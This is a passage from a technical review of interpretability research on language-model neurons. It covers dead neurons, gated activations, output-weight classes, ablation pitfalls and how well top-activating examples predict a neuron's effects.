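where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If this number is zero or negative, no text can activate a ReLU neuron. A positive number doesn't settle the question, because real text may never produce the vector needed to activate the neuron.

A neuron can also be dead in the sense that it fires but has no effect, like the entropy neurons in the version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm. Detecting such neurons requires an intervention.

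### What silence on 20 million tokens shows

Suppose each token independently has a probability p of activating a neuron. The chance of seeing no activations in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, of about

p ≤ 3 / n

For 20 million tokens, the limit is 1.5 in 10 million. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at this rate would have fired about 27,000 times during one pass through the data. A ReLU neuron's own weights receive a gradient from the prediction loss only when it fires, so a neuron that never fires on the test data could still have received a gradient on about 27,000 training tokens.

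The bound is weaker when tokens aren't independent. Suppose the sample consists of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron fires ten times in every document about some obscure subject and never elsewhere. The sample then gives only 20,000 independent chances to see the neuron fire. Even if it never fires in the sample, the subject could still appear in 1.5 of every 10,000 documents, which would mean about 270,000 firings in the training data. The bound also assumes that the test text has the same mix of subjects and languages as the training data. A neuron that responds to a language missing from the sample could fire as often as that language appears in the training data.

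*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) found that about half of all neurons in OPT-6.7B stayed unused over the first 150 tokens of a text. On an average token, 97% of neurons are off, so if all neurons fired independently at the same rate, only about 1% (0.97¹⁵⁰) would remain unused. Part of the gap probably comes from neighbouring tokens activating the same neurons, but part must come from some neurons firing much more often overall than others.

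Inactivity on a short sample is even weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example stayed inactive across all the examples of a task, and it warns against pruning neurons too readily.

### When "off" isn't zero

Dead neurons are easy to count in models that use ReLU, because inactive neurons output exactly zero. But gated designs such as SwiGLU have largely replaced ReLU, according to *Prox* (2026). *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that 94.8% of values in a 1.5-billion-parameter model were exactly zero after ReLU, compared with only 0.0002% after Swish.

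A gated neuron below its threshold can still write a substantial vector. If its gate input is −1, Swish returns about −0.27, and if its other factor, w_in · x, is 4, the activation is −1.08. This is larger in magnitude than the activation of a neuron with an open gate whose gate input and second factor are both 1, which is 0.73. If the first neuron's gate input were −10, its activation would be only about −0.002. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a weakly negative gate can produce an activation of either sign, depending on the second factor.

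These small negative values affect the model's predictions. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) took the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution and set only their negative gate inputs to zero. To increase prediction error as much in Llama 3.1 8B, they had to do the same to roughly 35% of the least unusual neurons. The 1% intervention also made the model much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, while the larger intervention left this ability mostly intact. Counting every neuron with a negative gate input as off would therefore ignore activity that the model uses.

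In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measure sparsity by setting the smallest activations to zero and finding the largest share they can remove while the model keeps 99% of its performance. This share tends to grow with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen families. The method can't identify dead neurons, because it removes different neurons on different tokens.

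In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) looked for dead neurons in gated models. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of its layer's median and a measure of its share of the training update was below 1% of the average. They chose these cutoffs by judgement, because they separated dead from living neurons in the team's own models. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons (about 1%) met both conditions on web text, almost all of them in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a larger model, about 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer met them.

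The stricter definition from OPT still works for some recent models. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU, and *Training nGPT* (2026) notes that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses the same function.

### Are silent neurons waiting for rare patterns?

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns. If so, some dead neurons could detect patterns that the test text didn't contain. In support, the layers with the most dead neurons are also where living neurons fire most rarely, and many of those living neurons are token detectors. But Voita and colleagues don't show an input that activates a dead neuron. Running the same neurons on much more text would help test this, because detectors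 for rare patterns should gradually start to fire.

The results from Rnj-1 count against this explanation, at least for that model. Dewulf and colleagues tested the model on four datasets: two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. About 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on any one dataset were dead on all four. Neurons that detect something specific to code or mathematics would have fired on that dataset, but the test cannot rule out neurons that detect something rare in all four.

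### Does the model have more neurons than it needs?

Wild and Anderson tested whether their model needed its silent neurons. After 50,000 of one million training steps, they found all the neurons that were inactive throughout one batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total, and set their outputs to zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a normal run. When they instead silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons, performance collapsed.

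The silenced group must have included some neurons that fire less than once in 8,192 tokens, so the model evidently didn't need many of those either. This is good evidence that the neurons contributed little to average accuracy, but some could still detect rare patterns, since losing a detector for one obscure name would barely change the average.

Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. If the first model simply had too many neurons, the new one should have used nearly all of its own, but the share in use was similar to before in every layer. In layer 0, the first model had used 7,455 neurons, and the new one used 1,364 of its 7,455. The new model also performed substantially worse. The number of neurons in use at the end of training is therefore not the number the model needs from the start. Neurons that later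 stop firing may be useful early in training, perhaps by providing more starting points, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How training silences neurons

Wild and Anderson found that few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 training steps, which included the highest learning rate, and many did so afterwards. Some silent neurons also recovered: 12.2% of those in the last layer were inactive on the first batch and active by the end. Both findings conflict with the traditional account, in which a large update pushes a ReLU neuron below its threshold on every input, so it receives no gradient and can't recover. A neuron can recover without any change to its own weights because earlier layers keep changing its input.

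The learning rate has some influence on how many neurons die. At the end of training, 37.4% of layer-0 neurons were still in use with a peak rate of 0.001, 13.3% with 0.003, and 19.9% with 0.005, so a higher rate didn't always leave more neurons dead.

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bug or Feature²* that, early in training, the weights of a ReLU network without mean-centring normalization tend to drift in a negative direction, which switches more neurons off. They observed the drift even when training on random data. This helps explain why so many neurons are off on any given token, but not why particular neurons are off on every token.

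Dewulf and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, which traces neuron death to Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). Muon evens out the strength of an update across its main directions, but not necessarily across neurons. A neuron with persistently small gradients can therefore keep receiving small updates, so it contributes little and its gradients stay small. When they modified Muon to give every neuron's input weights equal-sized updates, the dead neurons disappeared in all their experiments. In a 340-million-parameter model, the loss also fell from 2.591 to 2.561. OPT dates from 2022, two years before Muon, so its dead neurons must have another cause.

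A direct penalty on activity can also silence neurons. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model with a mild penalty on the size of its activations. More than 30% of neurons became permanently inactive, mostly within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. They revived almost all of these neurons by repeatedly mixing random noise into their gate weights. The model gained little from this, as its loss went from 2.297 to 2.298 and its average benchmark accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. However, the penalty still limited it to about 29 active neurons per layer on an average token.

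No single explanation fits all these models. Training procedures clearly cause many neurons to die in the newer ones, but some of OPT's silent neurons could still detect rare patterns missing from the test data.

### No examples to misread

Dead neurons are weak evidence against inferring a neuron's role from what activates it. A dead ReLU neuron has no top examples, so the method leaves its role unknown, whereas for year-suppressing neurons it leads to a wrong answer.

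An automated pipeline could still produce a false explanation for a dead neuron in a GeLU or SwiGLU model. Some activations will be slightly higher than others, so the software can always pick out the top 20 passages, and a language model asked what they have in common may well find a theme. Comparing the neuron's largest positive and negative activations with those of other neurons in its layer would catch most of these cases.

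## How far output weights and interventions recover a neuron's role

Researchers can also infer a neuron's role from its output weights, which even a dead neuron has. The inference is correct for the year-suppressing neurons, but both output weights and the interventions used to check them can be misleading.

### Comparing what a gated neuron reads with what it writes

A gated neuron reads two directions in the residual stream, w_gate and w_in, and writes one, w_out. Gerstner and Schütze sort these neurons into six classes by comparing the written direction with each of the two it reads, using the same cutoffs of 0.5 and −0.5 for the cosines:

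| | w_gate aligned with or opposed to w_out | w_gate roughly perpendicular to w_out |
|---|---|---|
| w_in aligned with w_out | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_in opposed to w_out | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_in roughly perpendicular to w_out | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the gate's cosine doesn't matter, because flipping w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's behaviour the same.

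The arithmetic is simplest when w_out is a multiple of w_in, say c × w_in. The neuron then adds

c × Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_in

While the gate is open, a positive c strengthens the residual stream's existing component along w_in, and a negative c removes some of it. In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than w_in. If w_in represents the prediction "review" and the gate opens when a verb is likely, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens "review" only where a verb is likely. A proportional change neuron instead writes along its gate direction, with a size and sign that depend on w_in. The OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "when" through a negative activation belongs to this class.

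In Llama-3.2-3B, more than 80% of the neurons that write along a direction they read are conditional enrichment neurons. This class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Neurons that write along a direction they read are rarer in late layers, where they often belong to the depletion or proportional change classes. The median cosine between w_in and w_out is accordingly positive in the earlier layers of every model and negative at the end. The pattern may be specific to gated models, because Gurnee and colleagues found the equivalent of depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2.

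The other three quarters of Llama-3.2-3B's neurons are labelled as having orthogonal output, but many are only roughly orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, while the cosines of many of these neurons cluster visibly above or below zero. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" might well have a cosine of 0.3 between those two directions.

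In most neurons, the two reading directions are nearly perpendicular, but in several case studies both detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both has a strongly positive activation only when both are present, so it can detect (1, 1) more precisely than a neuron that reads one direction twice.

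### A depletion neuron that sometimes strengthens its token

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows how much a weight-based class can leave out. Its w_in points towards forms of "again", and its w_out points away from them. Its gate weights point mostly the opposite way from w_in (cosine −0.72). By the definitions above, it is a depletion neuron, so we would expect it to weaken "again" wherever that word is a candidate.

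Gerstner and Schütze also looked at where the neuron is active in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text, and found three situations:

| Gate input | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on "again" | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers it | Punctuation, often before "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises it | No obvious connection to "again" |
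| Slightly negative | Positive | Slightly negative | Raises it | "Again" is plausible, as on the token "once" |

In the first row, the residual stream contains evidence both for and against "again". The neuron may be there to stop the model from choosing "again" over a similar word that fits better. A reader who saw only these passages would probably conclude that the neuron predicts "meanwhile" and "instead". That is partly right, because making "again" less likely makes the alternatives more likely, but the reader would have no reason to think of "again".

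To explain the second row, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the residual stream sometimes points away from "again" for unrelated reasons, since a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The neuron would then be correcting this side effect.

The third row contradicts the neuron's class. Where "again" is a reasonable continuation, the gate input is slightly below zero, Swish returns a small negative number, and the neuron reinforces the token it supposedly depletes. Seeing this requires both the weights and the top examples. Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations, and they chose their six case studies, all from the last few layers, because they were easy to interpret. Their account of the neuron's role is therefore a reasonable guess, though the signs in the table follow from the arithmetic.

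### Descriptions built from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) automates describing neurons and sparse-autoencoder features by their effects on the model's output. One method, vocabulary projection, multiplies a unit's output vector by the unembedding and gives a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to describe. The other, token change, sets the unit's activation to a high value on 32 random text snippets and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. Both need far less computation than searching a large corpus for the examples that most activate the unit.

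They scored every description on two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five, which would happen about half the time by chance. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same for each of two random units. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

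The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test (input / output):

| Description built from | Neurons, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Residual-stream features, Gemma-2 2B | MLP features, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 85.6 / 36.9 | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 / 45.8 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 |
| Token change | 74.0 / 43.8 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 |
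| All three, evidence pooled | 86.2 / 41.8 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 84.9 / 44.6 | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 |

Descriptions of neurons based on their top-activating text predict activation very well but predict effects barely better than chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowing what activates a neuron often doesn't reveal its effect, because it covers 2,560 randomly chosen neurons from every layer instead of a few unusual kinds. Output-based descriptions predict effects better but still fail more than half the time. Some of those failures probably come from the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. They also point out that MLP units may be hard to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. Amplifying one neuron may not produce text with a recognizable theme.

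Combining input and output evidence clearly works best for the Gemma features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, where it raised both scores by about 5 to 10 percentage points over the best single method. They conclude that combining works best, but this isn't true of the neurons. Their input score was about the same as with top-activating text alone, and their output score was 4 points lower than with vocabulary projection alone. For neurons, combining the evidence is a reasonable compromise but brings no real gain.

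The method is also limited for suppression neurons because, for simplicity, Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between concepts that a unit promotes and concepts that it suppresses. A description that mentions years could therefore fit a neuron that promotes them or one that suppresses them, although the list of projected tokens contains enough information to tell which.

Some roles can't be described by a list of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give positional features as an example. Neurons that switch off attention heads are probably another, since their effect on tokens changes from text to text. Vocabulary projection also works less well in early layers, which would make sense if neurons there act mainly through later layers.

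### The error in direct logit attribution

Vocabulary projection ignores the residual stream that a neuron's output is added to. Direct logit attribution partly accounts for it, but misses entropy neurons because it holds the normalization scale fixed. Baroni and colleagues used the attention heads of GPT-2 Small to measure how much this simplification matters for ordinary components.

Let c be what a component adds to the final residual stream, r everything else, and u the unembedding vector of a token. The scale is s with the component and s′ without it. Ignoring LayerNorm's other operations, the true direct effect on the token's logit is

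u · (r + c) / s − u · r / s′

while direct logit attribution gives u · c / s. Subtracting the first from the second leaves an error of

(u · r) × (1/s′ − 1/s)

The error depends on the logit that the rest of the model produces. Suppose the rest contributes 20 and the head adds 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%, the rest then contributes about 20.4, so the logit falls by only about 0.1, a fifth of the effect that attribution assigns to the head.

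Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in a copy of the model with some extra training, and zero in the version without LayerNorm, where s and s′ are the same constant.

The experiment didn't include neurons, and the average error for neurons could be larger or smaller. If the vector a neuron writes points partly along the residual stream, halving its length roughly halves both the attribution and the error, so shortening the vector barely changes the percentage error.

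However, the 49% may overstate the problem for predictions. A change in scale multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the logits are all far from zero, this mostly shifts them by a similar amount, which softmax cancels. Comparing the difference between two tokens' logits would exclude this shared shift from the error.

### What an ablation measures

Interventions include the effects on the scale and all later layers, so they avoid these errors, but their results depend on what the researcher puts in place of the neuron's activation. In the study of prompts that contradict a model's knowledge, this choice moved the share of changed answers in Llama-3-8B from 0.5% to 99.5%. Even the usual choice, the average activation, can be a value the neuron never takes. For example, if a positional neuron has an activation of 1 in the first half of a text and 0 in the second, mean ablation sets it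 to 0.5 everywhere. Any change in the output could then come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar value.

The strength of an intervention can also affect the result. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of the MLP output matrix in 22 models trained on text or DNA. Each row contains the weights from all of a layer's neurons to one entry of the residual stream, whereas a single neuron's w_out is a column. In each model, they picked a row with an extreme activation and either halved it or removed it. In two Qwen2.5 models, halving the row did more damage than halving a typical row with large weights, but removing it did not. In the text encoder MosaicBERT, the opposite happened.

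Removing the chosen row changed the loss by between −0.8% and +699%, and the row's weights were a poor predictor of the change. Weight size had a correlation of 0.44 with the damage over all 22 models, but −0.04 among the ten text decoders, the models that predict the next token. Removing other rows with very large weights typically raised the loss by only about 0.1%. Gurnee and colleagues did find an entropy neuron by looking for large weights, but if neurons resemble these rows, weight size can help find candidates without showing how important they are.

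Ablating one unit at a time can also miss the combined effects of several units. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that the damage from removing two important rows from the same layer didn't equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In one DNA model, removing two rows together did much more damage than removing them separately. A neuron that seems harmless to remove could therefore belong to a group that the model depends on.

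Intervening on each neuron individually also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients. Baroni and colleagues tested it on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 480 prompts about which of two people received an object. The estimates were no more accurate in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The model's other nonlinear operations must therefore cause much of the error, so correcting how attribution patching handles LayerNorm's scale would not be enough to make it accurate.

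### The case for reading triggers

The alternatives to reading a neuron's triggers are clearly imperfect, and reading triggers works for many neurons. One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B, 28.4737, is most active where "review" or a similar word comes next, and its output weights promote "review". A small transformer trained on Sudoku is an even better example, because an intervention confirms that what activates the neuron matches its role.

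In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each token places one digit in one cell, and the model solves 97.5% of unseen puzzles. They searched the last MLP block for neurons that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. They found 91 such neurons for the 81 cells, with one each for 71 cells and two each for the other ten. When a neuron fires, it promotes the tokens for its own cell and hardly affects those for other empty cells.

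They then took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The correct token's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's correct token rose by 0.7. The other cell is a good control because it is in the same state on the same board.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found from the output weights that a neuron that activates when only a 5 fits in a cell raises all nine digits for that cell almost equally. Earlier layers have already put the right digit first among the nine in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron determines which cell the model fills next, not which digit goes there. The trigger alone would give nearly the right role, but it would wrongly suggest that the neuron promotes the 5.

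Sudoku also suits the method unusually well. The researchers could compute the number of possible digits for every cell and test the neurons against it directly, whereas nobody has a list of the right properties to test in ordinary text. The neurons are also in the last layer, where few later steps can change their effect. The example shows that trigger and effect can match very closely, but not how often they do in a general language model.

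Only some kinds of exception are known to be rare. Stolfo and colleagues selected six entropy neurons out of 3,072 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and strong positional neurons are about as rare in the one layer where Voita and colleagues describe them in detail. But suppression neurons made up as much as a quarter of a layer in the Phi models, and nobody has counted the neurons that control attention heads.

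The randomly chosen Llama neurons allow a rough estimate of how often top-activating text reveals a neuron's effect. The estimate assumes that the judge always chose correctly when a description captured the effect and guessed otherwise. Under that assumption, a success rate of 36.9% means that about 5% of the descriptions based on top-activating text captured the effect, compared with 19% for vocabulary projection. Both figures are probably too low because the test is noisy, but the noise affects both methods and gives no reason to think that mismatches are confined to a few unusual neurons.

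The best defence of input descriptions is that many, including OpenAI's, claim only to predict activation, which is enough for some purposes. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used a single neuron in Pythia 6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages. The researchers selected the functions that activated the neuron most, up to a total of 16 million tokens. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean it contained all the JavaScript and nothing else.

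They then trained GPT-2 XL further on the selected code. Its perplexity on new JavaScript was 3.02, compared with 3.01 after training on correctly labelled JavaScript and 3.59 after training on a random sample. The neuron's output weights were irrelevant to this task, so a description of what activates the neuron was enough.

But anyone who accepts this defence can no longer infer a neuron's role from what activates it. The defence doesn't help someone who wants to suppress a behaviour, edit a fact or explain why a model gave a certain answer, because all of these depend on what the neuron does. The labels make it easy to confuse trigger with role, since "year neuron" could mean a neuron that fires around years or one that produces them, and a reader will often assume both.

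### Are neurons the wrong unit?

A different objection is that neurons are the wrong unit to label. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron must help represent several, and this overlap could cause a mismatch between what activates a neuron and what effect it has. Sparse-autoencoder features are meant to separate the concepts, so each feature may have one trigger and a matching effect.

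The evidence suggests that features have a similar gap, though its size varies. For Gemma-2 residual-stream features, descriptions from top-activating text predicted activation better and output-based descriptions predicted effects better, as with neurons. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, descriptions from top-activating text scored 71.8% on the output test for residual-stream features, about the same as token change (72.0%) and better than vocabulary projection (64.2%).

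Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features:

| Relation between input and output descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Output description is more general | 23% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The sample included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so features in general may match less often.

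Features can also be dead, as up to 29% are in some Gemma-2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate a sample of these dead features, using about 1,600 prompts per feature built from the tokens in its output description. They succeeded with 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features, usually with a prompt of just the BOS token and one other token. Output tokens are therefore often a good clue to what activates a residual-stream feature, although with so many prompts per feature, some of the successes may be luck.

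Another response is to keep the neuron and split up its weights. Avrahamy and colleagues rotate a weight vector until its effects concentrate on a few tokens, set those tokens aside and repeat, which gives up to 50 "vocabulary channels" per vector. They then had a language model write sentences to match each channel's description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the model and layer, these sentences activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated sentences did. With descriptions of the closest autoencoder features, the figure was 33% to 49%.

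Removing one channel from a neuron's gate weights mostly stopped the neuron from responding to inputs that matched that channel, while it still responded to others. This is good evidence that one neuron can have several separable triggers, though the result partly follows from the procedure, which assigned each input to the channel it matched best and then deleted that channel. The results were weakest for Gemma-2, including its early layer.

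However, all of a neuron's output channels contribute whenever it fires, as Avrahamy and colleagues note, so splitting its trigger doesn't split its effect in the same way. A neuron that fires on both cooking and tax law adds the same w_out in both cases, apart from its strength and sign. Avrahamy and colleagues' descriptions beat those from top-activating text, but that comparison didn't test effects, because the judge decided which description better explained an activation.

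Mixture also can't explain the clearest exceptions. The year-suppressing neurons have a recognizable trigger and effect, which involve the same set of tokens but have opposite signs. A better unit would still need separate descriptions of what activates it and what it does.

### Selectivity in larger models

Most of the neurons in these studies come from small models, so the gap might shrink as models grow. Dravid and colleagues studied how neurons change with scale in the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two models of similar size and paired neurons whose activations were each other's closest match, which they call Rosetta neurons.

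The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons N, roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by about 60%. Untrained models had very few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from doesn't by itself explain the growth.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective with scale. In Pythia, the average kurtosis of their effects on the vocabulary rose, and their top examples came increasingly from code and mathematics. The effects of the other neurons stayed close to a bell curve. Non-Rosetta neurons can be much less precise even when they seem to have the same trigger. Another neuron that activates on JavaScript, but isn't a Rosetta neuron, scored only 0.09 on the filtering task, against 0.06 for random selection.

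Larger models therefore seem to have more neurons that are easy to label, but these make up a smaller share of the network. This doesn't show that their labels are better guides to their roles, because Dravid and colleagues measured the selectivity of the outputs and the subject matter of the triggers separately, and didn't test whether the two agree for each neuron. Kurtosis can't show whether they agree, because it doesn't depend on sign. A neuron that lowers the logits of years counts as just as selective as one that raises them.
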